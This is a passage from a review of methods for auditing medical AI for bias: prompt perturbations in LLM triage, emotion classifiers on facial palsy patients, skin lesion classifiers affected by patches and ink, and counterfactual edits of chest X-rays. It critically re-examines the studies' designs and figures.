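One remedy is to collect several answers to each prompt. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) does this for the original prompt and the altered one, then measures how similar the original answers are to each other and to the altered prompt's answers. A permutation test shows whether the difference between these two sets of similarities is larger than chance would explain.

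Another remedy is to make the model always choose the most likely word. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) does this in a test of how models rate the urgency of emergency patients' care. As with image classifiers, though, it is better to compare the model's probabilities, when available, than its labels.

Fixed answers also do not solve the wording problem. The triage test adds a block of text stating one fact about the patient, such as their housing situation, and compares the result with that of the original prompt. It counts any change as an effect of the added phrase, so it needs the equivalent of a sham edit, such as an irrelevant fact of similar length in the original prompt.

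*Compared to What?* (2026) checks for both problems by comparing each edit with a repeat of the same prompt and with a paraphrase that keeps its meaning. It uses edits from *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), in which a language model rewrote clinical texts, for example to swap the patient's gender or make the patient sound less certain. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, medical question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeating the prompt did. These included all 12 combinations in which the edit made the patient sound uncertain or use more colourful language, but only two of the 12 with other edits. In some of the 14, the edit's effect was no larger than that of a paraphrase.

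Other effects are probably too large to come from ordinary sensitivity to wording. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine language models 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases. The versions had the same clinical facts but described the patient differently. The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for patients described as LGBTQIA+ as for other groups.

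The result can also depend on the form of the question. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) asks models to rate an application from 1 to 5, to accept or reject it, or to rank it among four, and finds that the choice of question format can matter about as much as the applicant's demographic group. A hospital that uses a language model to sort patients should therefore test it with the exact prompt and answer format it uses in practice, and repeat the test whenever either changes.

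## Emotion classifiers and patients with facial palsy

Clinics already use emotion classifiers on patients with facial palsy. *Artificial Intelligence in Facial Palsy Treatment* (Müller, Pfister and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used software to measure the results of surgery or other treatment. Two of the programs, FaceReader and Affdex, estimate emotions, but researchers have validated them in these patients only for neutral and happy expressions.

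Errors could mislead a surgeon about whether an operation worked. *Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Facial Palsy* (Elsherbini, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Dusseldorp and colleagues with 39 patients who had received a muscle transplant to restore their smile. The patients watched funny videos while Affdex scored their faces. Nine healthy viewers had median scores of 100 for joy and 0 for negative emotions. Patients whose surgeons had connected the new muscle only to a chewing nerve scored 0 for joy and 48 for negative emotions. These patients may have smiled very little, but the videos probably didn't upset them.

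Two studies that a group in Jena published in 2024 investigate whether facial asymmetry contributes to such errors.

### The participants and the twelve properties

In *The Power of Properties*, Büchner and colleagues tested two published classifiers, ResidualMaskNet and HSEmotion-7, without further training, which would have changed the behaviour they wanted to examine.

The 36 healthy participants, aged 18 to 67, imitated the six basic emotions four times per session in random order. In some sessions they wore electrodes that measure muscle activity through the skin. The researchers used software to remove the electrodes from copies of the photographs taken in those sessions. The 36 patients, aged 25 to 72, had chronic palsy on one side of the face. They wore no electrodes, and their photographs in the dataset show only happy expressions.

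Each image's label is the expression the person was told to make. This avoids disagreements between annotators, but a patient's smile counts as "happy" even if the palsy has made it barely visible.

The dataset contains 8,952 images. The published accuracies imply 288 photographs of healthy participants per expression without electrodes, 560 with electrodes and 560 edited copies. That is about 235 images per healthy participant, compared with only 14 per patient. Edited copies make up more than a third of the dataset.

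The researchers recorded twelve properties:

| Property | Values | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Number | Age at the recording |
| Weight | Number | Measured at the recording |
| Gender | Two values | Questionnaire |
| Facial palsy | Yes or no | Diagnosis |
| Participant | Identification number | Recording log |
| Session | Number | Recording log |
| Electrodes attached | Yes or no | Recording log |
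| Electrodes removed by software | Yes or no | Editing log |
| Volume difference | Number | Compares the two sides of the face in a 3D scan |
| Eye-line deviation | Angle | Landmarks at the eyes |
| Midline deviation | Angle | Landmarks along the bridge of the nose |
| LPIPS | Number | A neural network compares images of the two halves of the face |

A higher LPIPS value means that the two halves look less alike. The volume difference is less clear than the other measures. It comes from the patients' 3D scans, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained it for the healthy participants, whom they recorded with a frontal camera.

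### Accuracy with and without electrodes

The table gives the percentage of correct labels for healthy participants. "Removed" refers to the edited copies.

| Expression | ResidualMaskNet: none | Attached | Removed | HSEmotion-7: none | Attached | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 82.29 | 36.25 | 82.86 | 66.32 | 36.07 | 54.82 |
| Disgusted | 60.42 | 0.00 | 44.11 | 82.99 | 10.89 | 66.07 |
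| Fearful | 33.33 | 0.71 | 20.36 | 60.76 | 58.39 | 45.89 |
| Happy | 95.83 | 66.96 | 73.04 | 87.85 | 45.89 | 46.07 |
| Sad | 13.19 | 0.18 | 8.57 | 81.25 | 75.18 | 76.96 |
| Surprised | 65.62 | 98.21 | 47.50 | 55.90 | 45.00 | 49.46 |
| Average | 58.45 | 33.72 | 46.07 | 72.51 | 45.24 | 56.54 |

Electrodes lowered the average accuracy of both classifiers by about 25 percentage points or more. ResidualMaskNet recognised surprise far more often with electrodes than without, but its accuracy for disgusted, fearful and sad faces fell almost to zero. This suggests that it labelled many faces with electrodes "surprised" whatever their expression, so it probably did not get better at recognising surprise.

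Removing the electrodes by software recovered about half of ResidualMaskNet's average loss and two fifths of HSEmotion-7's. It made almost no difference to HSEmotion-7's performance on happy faces and worsened it on fearful ones. Büchner and colleagues suggest that the removal left artefacts or that the electrodes had hindered the participants' facial movements. A sham edit, which runs the removal software on photographs that never contained electrodes, could help to decide between these explanations. If the sham edit lowered accuracy, artefacts would be at least part of the cause.

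For patients, ResidualMaskNet recognised 60.64% of the happy expressions and HSEmotion-7 recognised 65.81%, both far below the results for healthy participants without electrodes.

### Recounting the significant results

The researchers then ran their committee of three tests on each property and each output score, with the true expression held fixed. The table gives the number of output scores, out of seven, for which the majority found a significant relationship:

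| Property | HSEmotion-7 | ResidualMaskNet |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 6 | 7 |
| Weight | 7 | 7 |
| Gender | 6 | 5 |
| Facial palsy | 7 | 7 |
| Participant | 6 | 6 |
| Session | 3 | 6 |
| Electrodes attached | 7 | 7 |
| Electrodes removed | 7 | 7 |
| Volume difference | 6 | 5 |
| Eye-line deviation | 5 | 3 |
| Midline deviation | 3 | 6 |
| LPIPS | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 70 of 84 | 73 of 84 |

These totals match the published ones, but the published percentages are wrong. The paper gives 87.50% for HSEmotion-7 and 91.25% for ResidualMaskNet, and repeats the second figure in its abstract. The correct percentages are 83.3% and 86.9%. The published percentages would be correct for 80 combinations, but there were 84.

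The total for symmetry has a similar error. The paper reports significant results in 54 of 70 combinations (77.14%), counting facial palsy and the four symmetry measures. The table shows 56 significant results (80%). Without facial palsy, the four measures are significant in 42 of 56 combinations (75%). None of these corrections changes the paper's conclusions.

There are also fewer separate findings than significant results, because the seven scores sum to one. If palsy lowers the happy score, at least one other score has to rise. The patients appear only with happy expressions, so the study cannot show how either classifier scores a patient's angry face. A significant result for palsy and the angry score means that the classifier gives different angry scores to the smiles of patients and healthy people.

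The plots of the happy scores are more informative than the counts. On average, more symmetrical faces had higher scores. Among the patients, many scores were very high and many very low, with fewer in between. The average therefore describes few patients, and a clinic would need to know which patients the classifier fails on.

### Differences that the photographs cannot separate

The researchers made 3D scans of the patients with a system called 3dMD and computed a frontal view from each scan. They photographed the healthy participants with a different camera. Every image of a patient therefore differs from every image of a healthy participant in both the palsy and how the image was made, so no statistical test can separate the effects of the two.

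Comparing patients only with each other would remove this problem, because they all have the same kind of image. If the less symmetrical patients still had lower happy scores, the camera could not explain the difference. Both Jena studies instead combine patients and healthy participants when they test LPIPS.

The groups also differ because only healthy participants wore electrodes. In images without electrodes, HSEmotion-7 recognised 87.85% of healthy participants' smiles and 65.81% of patients' smiles. But across all images of healthy participants, including those with electrodes and the edited copies, it recognised only about 55% of smiles, which makes palsy seem to help recognition. The paper doesn't mention excluding the images with electrodes from the test for palsy, so the significant result for HSEmotion-7 may not reflect a harmful effect.

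Another reason to doubt the results for age and weight is that the dataset shows only 72 people. Classifiers may give one person higher scores than another because of their beard, skin or acting ability. Since images of people with nearly the same weight often show the same person, weight can be related to the scores just because it helps to identify individuals.

The participant numbers are a useful comparison because they have no visible meaning, yet they were significant in 12 of 14 combinations. Weight was significant in 14 and age in 13. The comparison isn't perfect, because the numbers may also separate patients from healthy participants, depending on how the researchers assigned them. A better comparison would be to give each person a random number, repeat the tests many times with new numbers, and check whether weight and age are more strongly related to the scores than the random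 numbers are.

The gender imbalance is less worrying for ResidualMaskNet. Most patients were women, and this classifier tended to give women higher happy scores than men. The larger share of women should therefore have raised the patients' average score, so it is unlikely to explain the classifier's lower accuracy on patients.

### Weakening a smile on one side

In *Facing Asymmetry*, Büchner and colleagues avoid many of these problems by changing the symmetry of artificial faces. They use FLAME, a 3D model that represents a head as a mesh of points. Separate sets of numbers determine the head's shape, pose and expression. Another model supplies the skin texture, and a program called DECA turns the result into a picture.

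An expression moves each point away from its position in the resting face. The researchers multiply this movement by two numbers, t and s:

Right side: position = resting position + t × movement

Left side: position = resting position + t × s × movement

Here t controls how far the expression has developed, from 0 (neutral) to 1 (complete), and s controls what fraction of the full movement the left side makes. If a complete smile raises each corner of the mouth by 10 mm, then s = 0.5 raises the left corner by 5 mm and s = 0 leaves it in place. Head shape, skin, pose, light and camera stay the same, so they can't explain a change in the score.

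The researchers created 200 artificial people and tested 17 classifiers, which were versions of seven basic designs trained on several datasets. Before changing the symmetry, they had to find an expression that the classifier would recognise, separately for each classifier, person and emotion. Each expression has 50 adjustable numbers. An optimisation algorithm tried many combinations of these numbers, kept those with higher scores, and varied them further, always with s = 1 and t = 1.

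The researchers rendered each resulting expression at ten levels of symmetry and at 90 points in time across the three seconds the expression takes to develop. This gave 900 pictures per person, emotion and classifier. They then calculated the signed property gradient for symmetry and averaged it over all pictures and people.

### Results on artificial faces

All 102 average gradients (17 classifiers times six emotions) were positive, so the scores tended to fall as the faces became less symmetrical. The permutation test found a significant effect for at least 129 of the 200 people in every reported combination, and for all 200 in most of them.

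The largest gradient was 0.0373 per step, for surprise in a version of the classifier PosterV2. Ten levels of symmetry make nine steps, so a steady response of this size would add up to

9 × 0.0373 ≈ 0.34

over the full range. PosterV2's surprise score would therefore fall by about 34 percentage points when one side stopped moving. This is an average over the whole three seconds, including the beginning, when the face is nearly neutral and symmetry can make little difference. The fall for a complete expression is probably larger.

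For happy expressions, the gradients ranged from 0.0028 to 0.0313, or about 0.03 to 0.28 over the full range.

Some gradients were small because the scores were low from the start. One version of DDAMFN++ gave even its best fearful faces an average fear score of only 0.013, so its fear gradient of 0.0002 is weak evidence that it is robust to asymmetry. The same problem affects the researchers' suggestion, based on four sizes of the classifier EmoNeXt, that larger networks may absorb more of the bias in their training data. The largest version had bigger gradients than the others for most emotions, but it also tended to start with higher scores, which had more room to drop.

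### Comparison with real faces

The researchers also tested the 17 classifiers on real photographs, using 288 happy expressions from healthy participants without electrodes and 503 from patients. They tested facial palsy and LPIPS as separate properties and found a significant relationship with the happy score in 33 of 34 cases. The exception was facial palsy for one version of a classifier called DAN.

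The average accuracies in the paper's main text are 97.40% for healthy participants and 58.25% for patients. These averages cover only the six classifiers trained on the FER2013 dataset, which the researchers chose because its recording conditions resembled their own. Across all 15 classifiers that got at least one answer right, the averages were 72.71% for healthy participants and 48.77% for patients.

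The table compares eight of the classifiers on happy expressions. The first five columns of numbers are percentages of correct labels, and the last is the average gradient per step.

| Classifier and training data | Artificial, s = 1 | Artificial, s = 0.5 | Artificial, s = 0 | Healthy | Patients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, AffectNet (7 classes) | 100.0 | 99.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 62.8 | 0.0242 |
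| PosterV2, AffectNet (7 classes) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.0 | 97.9 | 61.2 | 0.0234 |
| DAN, AffectNet (8 classes) | 88.5 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 91.3 | 45.9 | 0.0112 |
| EmoNeXt-Base, FER2013 | 97.5 | 71.0 | 10.5 | 99.7 | 70.4 | 0.0184 |
| ResidualMaskNet, FER2013 | 100.0 | 89.0 | 33.5 | 92.4 | 59.1 | 0.0251 |
| Segmentation-VGG19, FER2013 | 99.0 | 39.5 | 2.0 | 97.2 | 31.8 | 0.0238 |
| DDAMFN++, RAFDB | 100.0 | 99.0 | 69.0 | 91.0 | 76.3 | 0.0134 |
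| PosterV2, RAFDB | 100.0 | 80.0 | 25.5 | 8.7 | 38.2 | 0.0313 |

The gradient is not a good substitute for testing on patients when choosing a classifier. Segmentation-VGG19 and the first version of PosterV2 had almost the same gradient, but accuracy was lower for patients than for healthy participants by 65 percentage points with Segmentation-VGG19 and 37 with PosterV2. The correlation between the gradient and the loss of accuracy is only about 0.24 among the 11 classifiers, out of 17, that recognised at least 89% of healthy participants' smiles.

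The last row of the table suggests that something besides asymmetry differs between the groups and strongly affects recognition. This version of PosterV2 had the largest gradient for happy faces, so asymmetry should have made the patients' smiles harder for it to recognise, but it recognised far more of them than of healthy people's smiles. Two other classifiers also did better on patients. The different camera systems are an obvious possible cause.

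The two studies also report conflicting results for HSEmotion-7. It recognised 87.85% of healthy smiles and 65.81% of patients' smiles in *The Power of Properties*, but what appears to be the same classifier recognised none in *Facing Asymmetry*. The numbers of people and photographs match, so the faces are unlikely to be the reason. Matching the classifier's outputs to the wrong emotions could produce such a result, as could cropping the faces differently. Until someone finds the cause, HSEmotion's results in *Facing Asymmetry* deserve less trust than the others.

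### Asymmetry or a weaker smile?

Even on the artificial faces, asymmetry itself may not have lowered the scores. Each expression was the highest-scoring one the algorithm could find at full symmetry, so most changes to it would probably lower the score, including changes unrelated to symmetry. The direction of the effect is therefore less surprising than the 102 positive gradients make it seem.

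Reducing the movement on one side also makes the whole expression weaker. With s = 0, the face makes only half of the smile, so a classifier might respond to the missing movement and not to the difference between the sides.

The researchers' pictures already allow a fairer comparison. One face could have a full smile on one side and none on the other (t = 1, s = 0), and the other could have half a smile on both sides (t = 0.5, s = 1). The total movement is about the same in both, so if the first face had a lower happy score, asymmetry would be the more likely cause. The published gradients don't cover this comparison because they measure only the effect of changing s with t fixed.

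If classifiers respond mainly to weak movement, they may also fail on patients whose palsy affects both sides, even though their faces are symmetrical.

Another way to separate the two explanations is to make symmetrical faces from real photographs. *Use of artificial intelligence-based facial expression recognition for diagnosis and therapy monitoring* does this with 36 patients and 36 healthy controls who imitated happiness. The researchers mirrored the affected half of the face to make one image, mirrored the other half to make a second, and combined both halves in a third. ResidualMaskNet's scores for the three images distinguished patients from controls.

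The two mirrored images are equally symmetrical, so a difference between their scores must come from something other than symmetry, such as the strength of the smile. If both scored higher than the combined image, this would point to asymmetry as the cause. As a side effect, mirroring can change the apparent width of the nose or mouth.

Treatments that change real faces offer some further evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, Müller, Zeier and colleagues (2025) examined 11 patients before and three weeks after injections of botulinum toxin, which relaxes overactive muscles. The patients' smiles became significantly more symmetrical, but FaceReader's happy scores did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that the toxin also reduced the muscle activity on which FaceReader bases its scores.

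In a study by Boonipat and colleagues, which Elsherbini and colleagues summarise, 15 patients received a muscle transplant to restore movement. The share of FaceReader's output that indicated happiness during a posed smile rose from 13% before surgery to 42% afterwards, compared with 53% in healthy controls.

Together, these results are consistent with movement mattering more than symmetry, at least for FaceReader. But the toxin study had no control group and was very small. The confidence interval for the change in the happy score was −0.25 to 0.13, so a substantial effect in either direction is possible. The result also may not apply to the 17 classifiers in *Facing Asymmetry*, because FaceReader derives emotions from estimates of individual muscle movements.

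### Involuntary movements

Another important difference between the artificial faces and the patients is how the affected side moves. All the patients in the Jena studies had synkinetic palsy, in which some muscles contract involuntarily when the person moves others. It can develop when damaged nerve fibres grow back incorrectly. Müller and colleagues describe smiles in which an overactive muscle pulls one corner of the mouth down while the other side rises.

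The 3D model only reduces normal movement, and always on the left. Büchner and colleagues acknowledge that it does not include involuntary movements. An involuntarily lowered corner of the mouth, for example, may resemble sadness or disgust, so it could affect a classifier very differently from a smile that is weaker on one side. This may partly explain why the first version of PosterV2 recognised 87% of artificial smiles with one motionless side but only 61% of the patients' smiles.

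The existing 3D scans could help close this gap. Researchers could measure how the affected side of a patient's face moves during a smile, transfer that movement to the artificial faces, and increase it gradually. They could also record healthy people with the patients' camera system, which would show how much of the difference in accuracy comes from the camera.

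## Skin lesion and chest X-ray classifiers

Researchers have studied skin cancer classifiers using unedited image collections, pictures with objects pasted in, and photographs of the same skin before and after a real change. The most recent chest X-ray studies use generative models to edit images, and in some studies human readers check the edits.

### Turning the ABCD rule into measurements

Dermatologists use the ABCD rule to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles (nevi) under a skin microscope. The letters stand for asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures. A dermatologist scores each property, combines the four scores and compares the total with a threshold. In 2021, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, tested whether two successful types of classifier use the same properties. They needed values for thousands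 of images, so they approximated the dermatologists' scores:

| Property | Dermatologist's score | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Number of perpendicular axes (0 to 2) across which the lesion is nearly symmetrical | The same count, using only the outline; the lesion and its mirror image must overlap by more than 90% |
| Border | Number of border segments, out of eight, that end abruptly | 4πA/P², where A is the lesion's area and P its perimeter |
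| Colour | Number of colours present, out of six | The same count; a single pixel of a colour is enough |
| Dermoscopic structures | Number of different structures present, out of five | The same count, from existing labels for 2,594 images |

The border measure differs most from the original. It measures the outline's shape but not its sharpness, so a perfectly round mole has a value of 1 whether it ends abruptly or fades into the skin. The colour count is also easily wrong, since one dark hair across a mole could add black.

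### Results for 23 outputs

The first classifier, by Perez and colleagues, has separate versions for melanoma and for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. Each version scores 26 or 64 altered copies of an image and takes the average or the highest score. With three network designs, this gave nine sets of melanoma scores and six sets of seborrheic keratosis scores. The second classifier is a reduced version of the one that Gessert and colleagues used to win a 2019 competition. It computes a score for each of eight diagnoses.

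Reimers and colleagues held the true label fixed and ran three tests: partial correlation, a kernel test (HSIC) and a test that uses decision trees to predict one variable from the other. They counted a property as used if at least two tests found a dependence at a threshold of 0.01. They also tested four possible sources of bias. The table gives the number of outputs that depended on each property:

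| Property | Perez, melanoma (of 9) | Perez, seborrheic keratosis (of 6) | Gessert, eight diagnoses (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

The numbers above for dermoscopic structures come from the paper's table of individual test results, which disagrees with the counts of 1, 4 and 1 in its text.

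The evidence is strongest for asymmetry and border, which all three tests detected in all nine sets of melanoma scores. However, the nine sets come from only three network designs, so they are not independent. Both measures also depend on the lesion's outline. A ragged lesion is usually asymmetrical and has a low border value, so a network that responds to one of these properties will often appear to respond to the other.

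Reimers and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use dermoscopic structures but not colour, but their results for melanoma, the diagnosis the rule was designed to detect, suggest the opposite. Of the ten melanoma outputs (nine from the first classifier and one from the second), four depended on colour and none on dermoscopic structures. The crude colour count may have understated colour's influence, since Penzel and colleagues later found that melanoma networks relied heavily on colour.

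To check the tests, the researchers also tried four properties that should hardly matter, such as the angle of the lesion in the picture and the image's number in the archive. The paper reports that a majority of the tests found an influence in two of 92 combinations, although its table contains a third. The kernel test by itself found an influence in 12, when a threshold of 0.01 should produce about one false alarm. Five of the 12 involved the image number, which may have a real influence because it can reveal where an image came from, but the other seven are still too many for that threshold.

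A positive result from the kernel test alone is therefore weak evidence. For dermoscopic structures, this test found an influence on 20 of the 23 outputs, while partial correlation found an influence on only four. False alarms would not explain all 20, so some curved relationship probably exists. Reimers and colleagues suggest that lesions with many different structures are harder to classify but don't resemble any particular diagnosis. It is also possible that some structures raise a score and others lower it, which a simple count would hide. Testing the five structures separately would help decide between these explanations.

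### Why a property can matter for only one diagnosis

Asymmetry affected every set of melanoma scores from the first classifier and none of its seborrheic keratosis scores. Skin colour showed almost the reverse pattern. This is plausible because each network learns whatever separates its own classes, and an irregular outline that helps identify melanomas may be little use in recognising a keratosis. A clinic therefore can't assume that a result for one diagnosis applies to another, even within the same program. In the second classifier, for instance, age was related to the score for ordinary moles but not the score for melanoma.

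Some of these differences may come from the tests. The second classifier's training data included HAM10000, the collection of 10,015 images that Reimers and colleagues used to test most properties. Networks often fit their training images very closely, so their scores vary little among images with the same diagnosis, which makes a property's influence harder to detect. This could be why none of the second classifier's eight outputs appeared to depend on asymmetry.

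The results for skin colour and age may also reflect related properties. The researchers measured skin colour in a square of ten by ten pixels in the corner of each picture, and a different lamp or camera would also change this value. If they controlled only for whether a lesion was a melanoma, the other lesions would still include several diagnoses. Moles are more common in younger patients and keratoses in older ones, so a network for which keratoses resembled melanomas more than moles did would give older patients higher scores even if it used no signs of age.

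It is also debatable whether age should count as a bias. Reimers and colleagues say that classifiers should not base predictions on age, but a dermatologist may reasonably take a patient's age into account.

### Coloured patches and missed melanomas

The evidence that coloured patches are a problem is much clearer. The patches come from SONIC, a study of moles in children that placed large coloured patches next to the lesions. Every archive image with a patch shows a harmless lesion, so a network can learn to associate patches with harmless lesions. In the observational tests, 22 of the 23 outputs depended on patch size.

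But images with patches also differ from other images of harmless lesions in that they come from a single study and show children. A network that responded to children's skin, or to the study's camera, could produce the same result.

Penzel and Denzler avoided this problem by gradually fading patches into pictures of melanomas, which kept the lesion, patient and camera the same. They trained four network designs on two sets of images, an unbiased set without patches and a biased set in which half of the nevi had them. They chose ten melanomas that both the biased and unbiased networks had classified correctly, and added five different patches to each, none of which came from the training or test images.

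The table shows the average change in the output per step as the patch appeared, and whether the biased network's average prediction flipped to nevus. The last two columns show the biased network's accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Design | Gradient, unbiased training | Gradient, biased training | Flip? | Accuracy, test set with patches | Accuracy, test set without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
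| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 | Yes | 89.13% | 82.84% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 | Yes | 91.37% | 85.09% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 | Yes | 92.18% | 83.92% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 | No | 87.42% | 83.47% |

For ResNet18, biased training made the gradient almost nine times as large. In a clinic, this kind of flip would mean a missed cancer. Any unnatural edges on the pasted patches cannot explain the results, because the unbiased networks hardly responded to the same kind of picture. The difference must come mainly from the training data.

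A developer relying on test accuracy could easily have chosen the wrong network. On the test set with patches, all four biased networks were more accurate than their unbiased counterparts. The biased ResNet18, for example, had an accuracy of 89.13%, compared with 85.89% for the unbiased version.

The experiment is small, with 50 combinations of melanoma and patch for each network but only ten different melanomas. The researchers also chose melanomas that the networks had classified correctly, so the results don't show how often a patch would make a network miss a melanoma in practice.

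Both studies indicate that patches matter, but they tested different networks. The observational study examined classifiers built to win competitions, although it could not separate the effect of the patches from that of other features of the SONIC images. Penzel and Denzler did isolate the effect of the patches, but in networks they had deliberately biased. The obvious next step is to run the competition classifiers on melanomas with pasted patches.

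### Ink on the skin

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) marked the skin itself instead of editing images. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without marks from a violet surgical pen, then made a third set of pictures by cropping out the marks. They ran the pictures through a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe.

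Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier detects, and specificity is the share of harmless moles that it labels as harmless. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole.

| Pictures | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmless moles labelled melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
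| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. This is strong evidence because the same lesions were photographed with and without real ink marks. Lighting or camera position may have changed slightly between photographs, but such small changes are unlikely to explain 41 additional false alarms. The 95% confidence intervals for specificity are far apart, at 76.0% to 89.8% without ink and 36.7% to 55.2% with it.

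AUC fell much less than specificity because the ink raised the melanoma scores of both moles and melanomas, so most melanomas still ranked above most moles. If every picture had ink, a higher threshold could restore some of the lost specificity. But if a clinic marks only some lesions, no single threshold will suit both marked and unmarked ones.

Specificity was higher for the cropped pictures than for the unmarked ones, so cropping must have helped in some way besides removing the ink, perhaps by removing other irrelevant details or making the lesion larger in the frame. Cropping the unmarked pictures in the same way would show how much cropping helps when there is no ink to remove.

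Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images. If so, ink and patches both misled networks because they were correlated with a diagnosis in training. Ink made networks more likely to predict melanoma, which leads to unnecessary worry and perhaps surgery, while patches made them more likely to predict a benign lesion, which can cause them to miss a cancer. Heat maps also highlighted the ink, which occupies specific pixels, unlike asymmetry.

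### Changing the view of a chest X-ray

A chest X-ray can also contain clues about how it was taken. In a PA view, the beam passes through the patient from back to front, usually while the patient stands. In an AP view, it passes from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand. A network may therefore learn to use the view as a sign of disease.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) present RadCF, a generative model that can change the view of an existing X-ray. They simulated ten levels of false correlation between view and effusion (fluid around the lung) and trained a classifier at each level. With no correlation, changing the view changed the classifier's effusion prediction in 11% of cases, compared with 47% at the strongest level. On real X-rays, the AUC of all ten classifiers stayed between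 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem.

The researchers checked the edits with other classifiers rather than with radiologists. After RadCF changed the view, these classifiers recognised the intended view in 99.6% of images but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the checking classifier, but some edits may also have added or removed fluid. Such edits could account for much of the 11%, but they cannot easily explain the rise to 47%, because faulty edits should affect all ten classifiers similarly.

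Xing and colleagues also added copies of the training images with the view changed, which broke the correlation between view and effusion. At the strongest level of bias in this comparison, the share of changed predictions fell from 59% to 12%.

### Adding one finding and measuring the others

Many X-ray classifiers score several findings at once, and the score for one finding may depend on another. Sani and colleagues could not tell from their causal graph whether effusion influenced a pneumonia classifier, so they proposed adding effusion to an X-ray to find out.

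In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) did this kind of experiment on four other classifiers, using an editor that adds a finding to an X-ray from a written prompt. They started with X-rays whose reports mentioned no findings, added one of six findings, and measured how the classifiers' scores for the other five changed.

Adding effusion strongly changed one classifier's scores for every other finding, including pneumonia. Ark+ was the least affected classifier overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use unrelated findings as shortcuts.

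The researchers' own check of the edits gives reason for caution. A radiologist and a radiology resident each examined 400 edited X-rays without knowing the prompts. They considered 93% of the images realistic, and for the six findings in the experiment, they saw the requested finding in 89% to 99% of cases. But they found an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most prompts that did not include one, and in 92% of the images with added fluid in the lungs (edema).

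This side effect, like the wrinkles that appear along with grey hair, can make a good classifier look biased. If the editor also enlarged the heart in 40% of the X-rays to which it added a lung mass, a perfect classifier's average score for an enlarged heart would rise from 0 to 0.40. Cooke and colleagues therefore compared the scores with how often the readers had seen each finding. This helps if the readers noticed every unintended change.

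Two of the classifiers tended to report edema whatever finding the editor had added. This could be a shortcut, but a trace that the editor leaves in every image, such as a slight haze, would have the same effect. Asking the editor for a normal chest, as a sham edit, would help distinguish these explanations. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the 93% may be too optimistic because the readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison.

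Removing an object from an image can reveal a similar dependence. *PRISM* describes a classifier that still detected support devices, such as tubes, after an editor had removed them. The researchers attribute this to devices and effusion often occurring together in the data, which led the classifier to treat the remaining effusion as a sign of a device. Another possible explanation is that the edited image kept traces of the device that people could not see. In the published example, a classifier retrained with edited images correctly detected no device.

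### A test in which markers hardly mattered

Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, used Nano Banana, a general-purpose image editor, to remove letters, side markers and other labels from 100 X-rays with pneumonia and 100 normal ones. The AUC of a pneumonia classifier barely changed, from 0.965 to 0.967, so the classifier did not depend heavily on these markings to separate the two groups. Its scores for individual X-rays may still have changed.

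The researchers then added a small calcified granuloma, a lump that is usually a harmless scar, to the normal X-rays only. The average probability of "normal" for these images fell from 0.754 to 0.721, and AUC fell to 0.957. Peng and colleagues treat this as a move towards false alarms. But a chest with a granuloma is not entirely normal, and the classifier could only choose between "normal" and "pneumonia", so a slightly lower score is not obviously a mistake.

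The fall of 0.033 is also small enough that the editing itself could have contributed to it. Removing the markers left the AUC unchanged, which offers some reassurance because those images had passed through the same editor. A better comparison would be to apply a sham edit to the same 100 X-rays and measure the average probability of "normal".

Peng and colleagues also edited photographs of the back of the eye, and the effect again depended on the diagnosis. In images of central serous chorioretinopathy, in which fluid collects under the retina, adding a moderate mosaic-like pattern lowered a classifier's average score for the correct disease from 0.996 to 0.822. The same edit lowered the score for a type of bleeding in front of the retina from 0.983 to 0.857, while scores for some other diseases changed less. In an expert review, the pattern edits received an average plausibility rating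 of 4.56 out of 5, but the study reports no such ratings for the edited X-rays.

### Keeping the rest of the X-ray unchanged

One way to limit side effects is to copy the original pixels back into the edited image everywhere except where the finding should change. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026) blends the two images with a mask that sets how much of the edited version shows at each pixel. Wherever the mask is 0, the final image is identical to the original. This prevents an editor from blurring the whole X-ray, but it cannot prevent unwanted changes inside the mask, and the mask may cover the wrong area. The method is also unsuitable for properties that affect the entire image, such as the view.

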